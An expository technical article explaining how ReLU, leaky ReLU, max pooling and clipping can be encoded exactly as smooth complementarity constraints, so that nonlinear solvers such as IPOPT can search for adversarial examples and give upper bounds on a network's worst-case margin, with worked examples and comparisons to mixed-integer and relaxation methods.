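# Exact Reformulations of ReLU and Other Activations for Local Nonlinear Solvers, and the Adversarial Upper Bounds They Give

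## The worst-case problem and what an upper bound means

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. In images, the difference can be too small for a person to see. Finding such inputs can be framed as an optimization problem, in which the trained network is fixed and the goal is to find the input, within a set limit on the change, at which the network performs worst. General-purpose nonlinear solvers, such as the open-source program IPOPT, can handle large problems with many constraints. But they assume smooth functions, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common component of neural networks, has a kink. An exact reformulation replaces the kink with smooth constraints that describe the same network. A solver can then return a concrete input, and the network's scores at that input give an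 upper bound on its worst-case performance.

### The network, the margin and the allowed inputs

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, write a feedforward network with $L$ layers as a chain of equations. The input is $\hat z^{(0)} = x$, and then

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\hat z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} \quad (k = 1,\dots,L), \qquad \hat z^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}) \quad (k = 1,\dots,L-1).$$

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$, both already fixed by training. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each component of a layer is a neuron, with input $z$ (the pre-activation) and output $\hat z$. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, convolutions and the shortcut connections of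 residual networks are also linear, so they fit the same scheme. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, put the hat on the pre-activation instead.

The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For an input with correct class $y$ and some chosen wrong class $w$, the margin is

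$$f(x) = z^{(L)}_y - z^{(L)}_w .$$

A negative margin means the wrong class outscores the correct one. With ten classes there are nine margins, so fully checking one image requires solving nine optimization problems.

The allowed inputs form a ball around the original input $x_0$, $\mathcal C = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \delta\}$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm every coordinate may move by at most $\delta$, independently of the rest. In the $\ell_2$ norm the Euclidean length of the change may not exceed $\delta$. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker may spend the whole budget on a few pixels. Linear inequalities describe the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ balls, while the $\ell_2$ ball needs a quadratic one. For images one usually adds that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The worst-case problem is then

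$$f^* = \min_{x \in \mathcal C} f(x).$$

The example used below is a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons with $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$, and the margin $f(x) = 1 - 0.5\,\hat z_1 - 1.5\,\hat z_2$. The original input is $x_0 = 0$, and the allowed range is $-1 \le x \le 1$. The margin is 1 at $x = 0$ and falls to 0.5 at $x = 1$ and to −0.5 at $x = -1$. So $f^* = -0.5$, and $x = -1$ is an adversarial example.

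### Bounds from above and from below

Since $f^*$ is the smallest margin in the allowed set, the margin at any allowed input is an upper bound on $f^*$. This holds whether the input came from a careful solve, a crude one or a guess, and a better search only makes the bound tighter. The bound is valid only if the margin is the real network's and the input lies in $\mathcal C$. Li and colleagues therefore insist on encoding ReLU exactly with complementarity constraints (pairs of nonnegative quantities whose product is zero) instead of using a smooth approximation.

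No set of sampled inputs gives a lower bound, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried. A lower bound has to hold for every allowed input, and there are two ways to get one. Exhaustive search splits the problem into cases that together cover everything and settles each of them. Relaxation replaces the network's equations with weaker conditions that all true input-output pairs still satisfy, so the minimum over this larger set can only be lower than or equal to the true minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states this for a whole family of such methods.

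In the small network each hidden output lies between 0 and 1. If one forgets that both depend on the same $x$ and lets both equal 1, the margin comes to $1 - 0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, a valid but loose lower bound. Wong and Kolter use a tighter relaxation. For a neuron whose pre-activation ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, they allow the triangle

$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

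and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. On the small network it gives −0.5, the exact answer. Deep networks are seldom so kind.

A negative upper bound proves that an adversarial example exists, because the solver has found one. A positive upper bound is inconclusive, because the solver has only found an input that the network classifies correctly, and $f^*$ may still be far below zero. A positive lower bound proves that no allowed input makes class $w$ win, while a negative one may only reflect a loose relaxation. If the constant in the small network were 1.8 instead of 1, $f^*$ would be 0.3 and the network would be safe. The triangle relaxation would prove this with a bound of 0.3, but the cruder calculation would give an inconclusive bound of −0.2.

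### The same bounds under other names

Much of the literature uses loss where this subject uses margin, which swaps upper and lower bounds. A loss is high when the network does badly. In the simplest case, the loss is $-f(x)$ and the largest loss over the allowed set is $-f^*$, so an upper bound on the smallest margin is a lower bound on the largest loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) defines "adversarial loss" as this largest loss. Wong and Kolter prove an upper bound on it, a certified value that no attack can exceed, which corresponds to a lower bound on the margin. A local solver instead gives a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Tjeng and colleagues use the same distinction to classify training methods. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimizes an upper bound.

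| Quantity | An attack or local solve gives | A relaxation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin $f^*$ | upper bound | lower bound |
| Largest adversarial loss | lower bound | upper bound |
| Share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified | lower bound | upper bound |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example | upper bound | lower bound |

Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1. A gradient attack raised its test error to 4.11%, and their relaxation proved that no attack within that limit can raise it above 5.82%, so the true worst-case error lies between the two figures. For a conventionally trained network, the attack raised the error to 81.68%, but the relaxation gave an upper bound of 100%, which is uninformative.

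### The smallest change that alters the label

A second problem swaps the objective and the constraint. Instead of fixing the radius and minimizing the margin, it fixes the outcome and minimizes the distance:

$$\rho^* = \min_x \|x - x_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le 0 .$$

Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, illustrate both problems with examples from driving. The first is to find how far a steering wheel could wrongly turn if every camera pixel may be off by 5%, and the second is to find the smallest change that makes a person look like a stop sign. Since $f^*$ cannot rise as $\delta$ grows, and $\rho^*$ is the radius at which it first reaches zero, a program that solves the first problem exactly can solve the second by bisection.

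The distance to any input that satisfies the constraint is an upper bound on $\rho^*$, so a local solution gives an upper bound. This bound can be loose. In the small network, if $x$ may now take any value, the margin reaches zero at $x = -2/3$ on the left and at $x = 2$ on the right. A solver that starts on the right returns a distance of 2, three times the true one. On real networks, Salman and colleagues found that the distances from a gradient attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds, but their comparison doesn't show how much of that gap comes from loose upper bounds and how much from loose lower bounds.

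*Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, 2021) also requires the wrong class to have at least $\alpha$ times the probability of every other class, so that the network is confident in its error. In terms of the scores, this is the linear constraint $z_w \ge z_i + \log \alpha$ for every other class $i$. With $\alpha > 1$, the distance found is still a valid upper bound on $\rho^*$, but generally a looser one.

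### Local minima and how solvers find them

A global minimum is the lowest point in the whole allowed set. A local minimum is at least as low as every allowed point near it. In the small network, $x = -1$ is the global minimum, and $x = 1$, with margin 0.5, is a local minimum but not a global one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, shows how a search ends at the wrong one. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball its update is

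$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal C}\!\left(x^{(j)} - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla f(x^{(j)})\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal C}$ moves a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball this means clipping each coordinate. Every step costs one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient. From $x = 0.2$ in the small network the slope is −0.5, so PGD walks to the right, arrives at $x = 1$ and stays there with an upper bound of 0.5. From $x = -0.2$ it finds the adversarial example.

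Nonlinear solvers work with more information. They treat a problem in the general form of minimizing $F(v)$ subject to $h(v) = 0$ and $v \ge 0$, where the vector $v$ can hold the activations of the network along with its input. Under a regularity condition on the constraints (a constraint qualification), every local minimum satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions: there are multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ with

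$$\nabla F(v) + \nabla h(v)\lambda - \nu = 0, \qquad h(v) = 0, \qquad v \ge 0,\ \nu \ge 0, \qquad v_i\nu_i = 0 \text{ for all } i .$$

The first equation means that, to first order, no move that respects the constraints lowers the objective. The products at the end allow a multiplier to be positive only where its variable is at its bound. These conditions describe only a single point and its immediate surroundings. In the small network, both ends of the range satisfy them, $x = 1$ with multiplier 0.5 and $x = -1$ with multiplier 1.5, even though one margin is positive and the other negative. Saddle points and even maxima can also satisfy the conditions.

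An interior-point method reaches a KKT point by way of easier problems. Wächter and Biegler (2004), in *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm*, describe how IPOPT does it. The solver drops the bounds $v \ge 0$ and minimizes $F(v) - \mu\sum_i \ln v_i$ subject to $h(v) = 0$. The logarithm grows without limit as a variable nears zero, which keeps all variables strictly positive. In the KKT conditions this amounts to replacing $v_i\nu_i = 0$ by $v_i\nu_i = \mu$. For a fixed $\mu$ the solver linearizes the equations at the current point and solves for a step, which is Newton's method:

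$$\begin{pmatrix} H & A & -I \\ A^\top & 0 & 0 \\ N & 0 & V \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_v \\ d_\lambda \\ d_\nu \end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix} \nabla F + A\lambda - \nu \\ h \\ VNe - \mu e \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $A = \nabla h$, $V$ and $N$ are diagonal matrices with $v$ and $\nu$ on their diagonals, and $e$ is a vector of ones. The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the Lagrangian $F + h^\top\lambda$. The solver shortens the step until the variables stay positive and the new point makes enough progress, usually in either the objective or the constraint violation. After approximately solving the problem for one $\mu$, it lowers $\mu$ and continues from that solution. It stops when the error in the original KKT conditions falls below a tolerance.

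Second derivatives enter through $H$, and the method relies on the linearized equations being reasonably accurate over a short step. Wächter and Biegler therefore assume that the functions are twice continuously differentiable. COIN-OR's *Ipopt Documentation* advises users to meet the same condition and guarantees only a local solution.

### What the kink does

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where its input is zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. If the solver receives the network as an ordinary function, $H$ therefore contains no information about these kinks, and the gradient changes abruptly when a step crosses one.

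Yang and colleagues tried this with IPOPT on an engine design problem, in which a network predicts emissions and torque and the solver looks for the cleanest way to drive a given trip. After 3,000 iterations, the solver had not converged. It moved back and forth among points with similar objective values, and the error in the first KKT equation stayed high. With a network that used swish, the smooth function $a/(1 + e^{-\beta a})$, IPOPT converged in 25 iterations. This is only one sample problem, and Yang and colleagues only suspect that the kinks caused the difference, but the result fits the theory. Swish doesn't help someone who has to examine an existing ReLU network, because the swish network is a different function with different adversarial examples.

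Weaker notions of stationarity exist for functions with kinks. Yang and colleagues use the generalized gradient, which at a kink consists of all weighted averages of the nearby slopes, and call a point stationary if this set contains zero. At $x = 0$ in the small network, the slopes are 1.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. Zero lies between them, so the point counts as stationary even though it is the maximum.

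### The exact alternative

Between its kinks a ReLU network is an affine function, a linear one plus a constant. An activation pattern is the list that records which ReLUs are on and which are off at an input, and all inputs with the same pattern form a linear region. Many ReLUs never switch within the allowed set. If bounds $l \le z \le u$ hold for a neuron's pre-activation over all of $\mathcal C$, the neuron is stably active when $l \ge 0$ and stably inactive when $u \le 0$. It is unstable when $l < 0 < u$, and only unstable neurons make the problem hard. With $n$ of them there are up to $2^n$ patterns, though many belong to no input at all: the small network has two unstable neurons, but no input switches both on. Li and colleagues write the worst-case problem as a minimum over patterns,

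$$f^* = \min_{a \in \{0,1\}^n}\ \min_{x \in \mathcal P_a} f(x),$$

where $\mathcal P_a$ is the part of the allowed set with pattern $a$. For an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ ball each inner problem is a linear program. The difficulty lies entirely in the choice of pattern.

A mixed-integer program (MIP) gives that choice to the solver, with one binary variable $a$ per unstable neuron. The version of Tjeng and colleagues is

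$$\hat z \le z - l(1-a), \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le u\,a, \qquad \hat z \ge 0, \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

With $a = 1$ the first two conditions force $\hat z = z$, and with $a = 0$ the last two force $\hat z = 0$. In both cases the remaining upper limit has no effect as long as $l$ and $u$ are valid, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) work through for power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. The name "big-M encoding" comes from the older practice of using one large constant $M$ for both bounds. If the solver finishes, it returns $f^*$ itself. The encoding needs finite bounds, which makes the minimum-distance problem awkward because its inputs start without any. In the experiments of *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), that problem was considerably harder than the fixed-radius one, and only the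 smaller MNIST networks were manageable.

Whether a MIP finishes depends on how many neurons are unstable and how tight the bounds are. An older exact verifier could need hours for a network with 300 hidden neurons, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of them were stable. For one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. On a robustly trained network, the main solve took 0.08 seconds on average with the bounds $l$ and $u$ computed over the small ball, and 56 seconds with them computed over all valid images. Salman and colleagues caution that conventionally trained networks take much longer than robustly trained ones.

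No known method avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether an allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and closed gaps in their proof. The original proof relied on guessing an adversarial input and checking it, but did not show that the input could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and use a linear program to check whether a suitable input exists for it. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, they show that it is NP-hard even for networks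 with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four neurons wide.

If an adversarial example exists, then one with a short description exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. In general, no comparably short proof is known for the claim that none exists. A local solver searches only for adversarial examples, the answer that is easy to check.

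## Writing ReLU as smooth constraints without changing the network

IPOPT can carry out this search reliably only if the functions it receives have no kinks. The complementarity encoding removes them by giving every ReLU two nonnegative variables, $p$ and $q$. Li and colleagues write it as

$$z = p - q, \qquad \hat z = p, \qquad p \ge 0, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad pq = 0.$$

This formulation replaces the maximum with two linear equations, two sign conditions and one product condition, all of which have derivatives of every order. An optimization problem with such product conditions is called a mathematical program with complementarity constraints (MPCC).

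### One neuron, derived in two ways

The first derivation considers the possible signs of $z$. Any number can be written as the difference of two nonnegative numbers in infinitely many ways. For example, 3 is 3 − 0 and also 5 − 2. The condition $pq = 0$ allows only the one in which at least one of the two numbers is zero.

- If $z > 0$, then $p = z + q$ is positive, so $q = 0$ and $p = z$.
- If $z < 0$, then $q = p - z$ is positive, so $p = 0$ and $q = -z$.
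- If $z = 0$, then $p = q$, and $p^2 = 0$ makes both zero.

In every case, $p = \max(0, z)$ is the neuron's output, and $q = \max(0, -z)$ is the amount by which its input falls below zero.

Li and colleagues derive the same conditions from a small optimization problem. The ReLU of $z$ is the nonnegative number closest to $z$:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z) = \arg\min_{v \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 (v - z)^2 .$$

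With a multiplier $q \ge 0$ for the constraint $v \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is $\tfrac12(v-z)^2 - qv$. Setting its derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v - z - q = 0$. If $p$ is the minimizer, the KKT conditions are $z = p - q$, $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$, which are the encoding's constraints. The problem is strictly convex, so only the minimizer satisfies these conditions. The multiplier $q$ is the distance between $z$ and the nearest nonnegative number. For $z = -2$, that number is 0 and $q = 2$.

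Anyone who copies the formulas should check the sign of $q$. Li and colleagues define the encoding correctly, but they print the opposite sign in their derivation and in a worked example. This amounts to $z = p + q$, which would prevent any neuron from having a negative pre-activation.

The encoding moves the kink from the ReLU function to the feasible set. The constraint functions are smooth, but the permitted points in the plane of $p$ and $q$ form an L with a corner at the origin. The neuron is on along the positive $p$-axis and off along the positive $q$-axis. A neuron whose input is exactly zero lies at the corner and is biactive. Such sets are also difficult for solvers, which in practice often relax the product constraint to $pq \le \varepsilon$ or move the product into the objective as a penalty.

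### Every input has exactly one completion

For a network with $L$ layers, set $p^{(0)} = x$ and require, for each hidden layer $k = 1, \dots, L-1$,

$$W^{(k)}p^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} = p^{(k)} - q^{(k)}, \qquad p^{(k)},\, q^{(k)} \ge 0, \qquad p^{(k)}_j q^{(k)}_j = 0 \ \text{ for all } j .$$

The scores are $W^{(L)}p^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. The encoding is exact if, for each input $x$, the other variables satisfy the constraints exactly when they all equal the values that an ordinary forward pass computes.

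The proof is by induction on the layers. Once $x$ is fixed, the left-hand side for $k = 1$ is a known vector. The argument for one neuron applies to each of its components, so $p^{(1)}$ and $q^{(1)}$ are unique and $p^{(1)}$ is the true output of the first layer. If the outputs of layer $k-1$ are the true ones, the left-hand side for layer $k$ is the true pre-activation, and the same argument applies to $p^{(k)}$ and $q^{(k)}$. The last layer is affine, so the outputs of the layer before it determine the network's output.

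Li and colleagues conclude that the encoded problem has the same minimum $f^*$, because it has the same input-output pairs as the network. They also conclude that the objective at any feasible point, optimal or not, is an upper bound on $f^*$, because it equals the network's real margin at an allowed input. Conversely, one forward pass turns any allowed input into a feasible point, from which a solver can start.

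An earlier proof comes from robotics. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, wanted to show that a robot steered by a ReLU network settles down even while it makes and breaks contact with surfaces. Engineers describe contact by a linear complementarity problem: given a matrix $F$ and a vector $c$, find $\lambda \ge 0$ such that $F\lambda + c \ge 0$ and, in every component, one of the two is zero. In mechanics $\lambda$ can be a contact force and $F\lambda + c$ the gap between robot and surface, and there is a force only where there is no gap. A ReLU network fits this description if $\lambda$ lists all the $p$ variables and $F\lambda + c$ all the $q$ variables. For three hidden layers the matrix is

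$$F = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ -W^{(2)} & I & 0 \\ 0 & -W^{(3)} & I \end{pmatrix},$$

while $c$ contains the biases and the contribution of the input.

Such a problem may have several solutions or none. It has exactly one for every $c$ if $F$ is a P-matrix, which means that every submatrix formed by keeping rows and columns with the same indices has a positive determinant. Here each such submatrix is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. This is true for any weights, so the problem has exactly one solution for every feedforward ReLU network.

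If the network had loops, the constraints might not determine its activations uniquely. For example, if a neuron received its own output, with $p = \max(0,\, 2p - 1)$, both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ would satisfy the equation. Feedforward networks exclude this case because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

### The running example

From here on, the example keeps the two hidden neurons of the small network above but has a different output:

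$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(-x), \qquad f = 0.5 - 0.4\,h_1 - 0.8\,h_2, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

Its complete encoding has five variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\,p_1,\,q_1,\,p_2,\,q_2}\quad & 0.5 - 0.4\,p_1 - 0.8\,p_2 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & -1 \le x \le 1, \\
& x = p_1 - q_1, \qquad -x = p_2 - q_2, \\
& p_1,\, q_1,\, p_2,\, q_2 \ge 0, \\
& p_1 q_1 = 0, \qquad p_2 q_2 = 0 .
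\end{aligned}$$

Each value of $x$ fixes the other four variables:

| $x$ | $p_1$ | $q_1$ | $p_2$ | $q_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The margin is smallest at $x = -1$, where $f^* = -0.3$, so this point is an adversarial example. The other end of the range, $x = 1$, is a local minimum with a margin of 0.1, and at $x = 0$ both neurons are biactive. A local solver can therefore miss the adversarial example.

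The worked example that Li and colleagues give is a network with two neurons and one input $x$ between −1 and 1. Its output is $\operatorname{ReLU}(2x - 1) - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(0.5 - x) + 0.1$. Since $2\operatorname{ReLU}(0.5 - x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, and $\operatorname{ReLU}(t) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-t) = t$ for every $t$, the output is the straight line $2x - 0.9$. The example shows how to write down the constraints, but the function has only one local minimum, at $x = -1$, which is also its global minimum.

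The running example also shows why the encoding needs the product constraints. Without them, $p_1$ and $q_1$ could grow together while their difference stayed equal to $x$, and the objective would fall without limit. Upper bounds of 1 on all four variables, which the true values always satisfy, would keep the objective bounded but still allow false margins. For example, at $x = 0$, setting all four variables to 1 gives an objective of −0.7, a margin that the network doesn't have at any input.

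For some networks the linear conditions are enough. *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026), a study of power systems, drops the product and keeps only $\hat z \ge 0$ and $\hat z \ge z$. This is exact if the problem minimizes the network's output and every weight after the first ReLU layer is nonnegative. Lowering a neuron's output then never raises the objective, so an optimal solution can set each output to the larger of 0 and $z$. In the running example the output weights are −0.4 and −0.8, so minimization pushes the neurons' outputs up. A classification margin subtracts the weights of one class from those of another, so it nearly always has negative weights.

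### Equivalent forms and what the solver receives

Since $q = \hat z - z$, one can eliminate $q$ and write

$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z\,(\hat z - z) = 0 .$$

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that the product condition makes $\hat z$ equal to either 0 or $z$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of them.

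The product constraint can be written as $pq = 0$ or $pq \le 0$, which are equivalent because $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative. Yang and colleagues use the inequality, leaving out the redundant condition $pq \ge 0$, for numerical reasons.

The products of different neurons may also share one constraint. A sum of nonnegative terms is at most zero only if every term is zero, so

$$\sum_{k,j} p^{(k)}_j q^{(k)}_j \le 0$$

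replaces all the separate conditions. In the running example this is $p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 \le 0$.

All these versions describe the same feasible inputs, activations and margins, so they have the same $f^*$, and a feasible point of any version gives a valid upper bound. But the versions differ in the variables, derivatives and multipliers that the solver works with.

Eliminating $q$ saves one variable per neuron. But also substituting the formula for $z$ turns the product into $\hat z_j(\hat z_j - w_j^\top \hat z^{\text{prev}} - b_j)$, which involves every output of the previous layer, or 784 pixels for a first-layer neuron on MNIST. With $q$ as a separate variable, each product involves only two variables, and the sums over the previous layer stay in linear equations. Yang and colleagues report that the most successful nonlinear solvers introduce such slack variables when they handle complementarity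 constraints.

The summed constraint gives the solver one multiplier for the whole network instead of one for each neuron. It also allows different steps far from a solution, where many products are still positive. The linearized problem then requires only the total to reach zero, rather than every product, so a large decrease at one neuron can offset an increase at another. At a feasible point such offsetting is impossible, because the sign conditions prevent any linearized term from being negative. If the solver tolerates a violation of $10^{-8}$, separate constraints allow each of 500 products to be that large, while the summed constraint allows only their total to be.

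Yang and colleagues prefer the sum because it converges better in practice. They cite earlier work by Fletcher and Leyffer for this and do not compare the two versions themselves, so their preference is weak evidence for neural networks. Li and colleagues use one product per neuron, as do Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025) in *MathOptAI.jl*, a library that inserts trained networks into optimization models.

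Software can hide these choices. In the modeling language AMPL, Yang and colleagues join the inequalities $\hat z \ge 0$ and $\hat z \ge z$ with the keyword "complements", which leaves the solver to translate them into products. MathOptAI.jl uses the nonsmooth maximum by default, so users must select the smooth version if they want it. The library offers that version only with every neuron as a variable, because the constraints determine the neuron's output but do not give a formula to substitute elsewhere.

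### Which neurons need a product

The constraint $\hat z = z$ describes a stably active neuron exactly, and $\hat z = 0$ describes a stably inactive one, so neither needs $p$, $q$ or a product. Li and colleagues therefore first compute the bounds $l$ and $u$ with a fast method and then add complementarity constraints only for the unstable neurons. In the running example, both neurons are unstable. If the allowed range were $0.2 \le x \le 1$, both would be stable, and the problem would reduce to minimizing $0.5 - 0.4x$.

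This shortcut relies on correct bounds. Wrongly treating a neuron as always on and writing $\hat z = z$ allows negative outputs that the real network can't produce, so the model's objective may no longer be a real margin. Keeping the constraint $z \ge 0$ alongside $\hat z = z$ prevents this. A wrong bound then only excludes some allowed inputs, and the result is still a valid upper bound, though perhaps a looser one.

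Bounds can also help with the unstable neurons. Every true activation satisfies $p \le u$ and $q \le -l$, so adding these limits excludes none of them. Dowson and colleagues propagate the input bounds through the network to bound the new variables, and they note that this often improves the solver's performance even though the added bounds are redundant in theory.

The mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues uses the same two quantities. With $p = \hat z$ and $q = \hat z - z$, its four inequalities become

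$$0 \le p \le u\,a, \qquad 0 \le q \le -l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\} .$$

The mixed-integer encoding replaces the product with a binary variable that sets which of $p$ and $q$ must be zero. The complementarity encoding keeps the product, which needs no finite bounds, so it avoids the difficulty that the mixed-integer encoding has with bounds in the minimum-distance problem.

### Other piecewise-linear activations

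The pair $p$, $q$ splits a number into its positive and negative parts, and many other functions with kinks are linear in $p$ and $q$. Below, $z = p - q$ with $p, q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$, and $y$ is the output.

**Leaky ReLU** multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. Its encoding is

$$y = p - \alpha q .$$

For $z > 0$ this gives $z$, and for $z < 0$ it gives $-\alpha(-z) = \alpha z$. One can reach the same function without $p$ and $q$ through a condition from control theory. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe an activation as sector-bounded if it always satisfies

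$$(y - \alpha z)(y - \beta z) \le 0,$$

which means that its graph lies between the lines $y = \alpha z$ and $y = \beta z$. ReLU lies in the sector between slopes 0 and 1. The inequality alone permits the entire wedge between the lines, and Fazlyab and colleagues use it to enclose the true outputs in a larger set. Adding $y \ge \alpha z$ and $y \ge \beta z$ makes it exact. Neither factor can then be negative, so at least one of them must be zero, and $y$ is the larger of $\alpha z$ and $\beta z$. Slopes 0 and 1 give the three conditions of Raghunathan and colleagues, and slopes 0.01 and 1 give a common leaky ReLU.

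**Absolute value** is the sum of the two parts, $|z| = p + q$. The same split would save a pair of variables in the running example, because the second neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$, which is $q_1$. The margin is then $0.5 - 0.4\,p_1 - 0.8\,q_1$. When a problem minimizes an absolute value and nothing else pushes $p$ or $q$ up, it doesn't need the constraint on their product, because shrinking both parts by the same amount would improve any solution where both are positive. An $\ell_1$ distance in the objective becomes linear in this way.

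**The maximum of two numbers** $a$ and $b$ needs one pair for their difference:

$$a - b = p - q, \qquad y = b + p .$$

If $a$ is larger, $p = a - b$ and $y = a$. Otherwise $p = 0$ and $y = b$. Since $y - b = p$ and $y - a = q$, an equivalent form is $y \ge a$, $y \ge b$ and $(y-a)(y-b) = 0$. The minimum of the two numbers is $a - p$.

**Max pooling** takes the largest of several numbers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, typically the four values in a two-by-two window of an image. One way to encode it is to take maxima in pairs, first within two pairs and then between the winners, which needs three complementarity pairs for four values and $m - 1$ in general. A second way starts from the fact that the maximum is the smallest number $y$ with $y \ge a_i$ for all $i$. The KKT conditions of that small linear program are

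$$y \ge a_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^m w_i = 1, \qquad w_i\,(y - a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

The weights sum to one, so at least one of them is positive, and the product condition for that weight makes $y$ equal to the corresponding $a_i$. This version treats all entries alike, but its weights aren't always unique. If the values are 3, 3, 2 and 1, the first two entries can share the weight in any proportion. The output is still 3, so the upper bound remains valid, but the input no longer determines every auxiliary variable. If bounds show that an entry can never be the largest, one can leave it out of either version to make the formulation smaller.

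**Clipping** to an interval $[c, d]$, with $c < d$, replaces lower numbers by $c$ and higher ones by $d$. ReLU6, which clips to $[0, 6]$, is an example. The projection argument carries over directly, because clipping gives the number in $[c,d]$ closest to $z$. The two bounds have separate multipliers, $q$ for the lower and $r$ for the upper, and the KKT conditions are

$$z = y - q + r, \qquad c \le y \le d, \qquad q,\, r \ge 0, \qquad q\,(y - c) = 0, \qquad r\,(d - y) = 0 .$$

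When $z$ is below the interval, $y = c$ and $q = c - z$. When it is above, $y = d$ and $r = z - d$. Inside the interval, both multipliers are zero and $y = z$. If $c = 0$ and there is no upper limit, $r$ drops out and the constraints reduce to the ReLU encoding.

The same approach works for any continuous function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. Such a function is an affine function plus a weighted sum of terms $\operatorname{ReLU}(z - t_i)$, where the $t_i$ are its kinks, so it needs one complementarity pair per kink.

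### Where the encoding comes from

Raghunathan and colleagues used the three-condition form of ReLU in 2018 to certify classifiers against adversarial examples. They relaxed the exact problem to a convex semidefinite program, which gives a certified bound, and did not try to solve the exact problem itself. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) starts from the same three conditions. Aydinoglu and colleagues connected this work to complementarity problems, but their aim was to prove stability.

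The idea of giving the exact equations to a local solver came from optimization with surrogates, which are networks trained to imitate a slow calculation. Yang and colleagues wanted to replace an engine simulation that can take hours for a short drive. IPOPT had failed on the plain ReLU version of their problem, so they needed a network model that a nonlinear solver could handle and that could scale to problems too large for mixed-integer programming. They already had a mixed-integer model, based on work by Fischetti and Jo from 2018, that split each pre-activation into an output and a slack. They obtained the MPCC by keeping this split and replacing the binary variables with products. Generating adversarial images was one of their three original applications, alongside engines and networks of oil wells.

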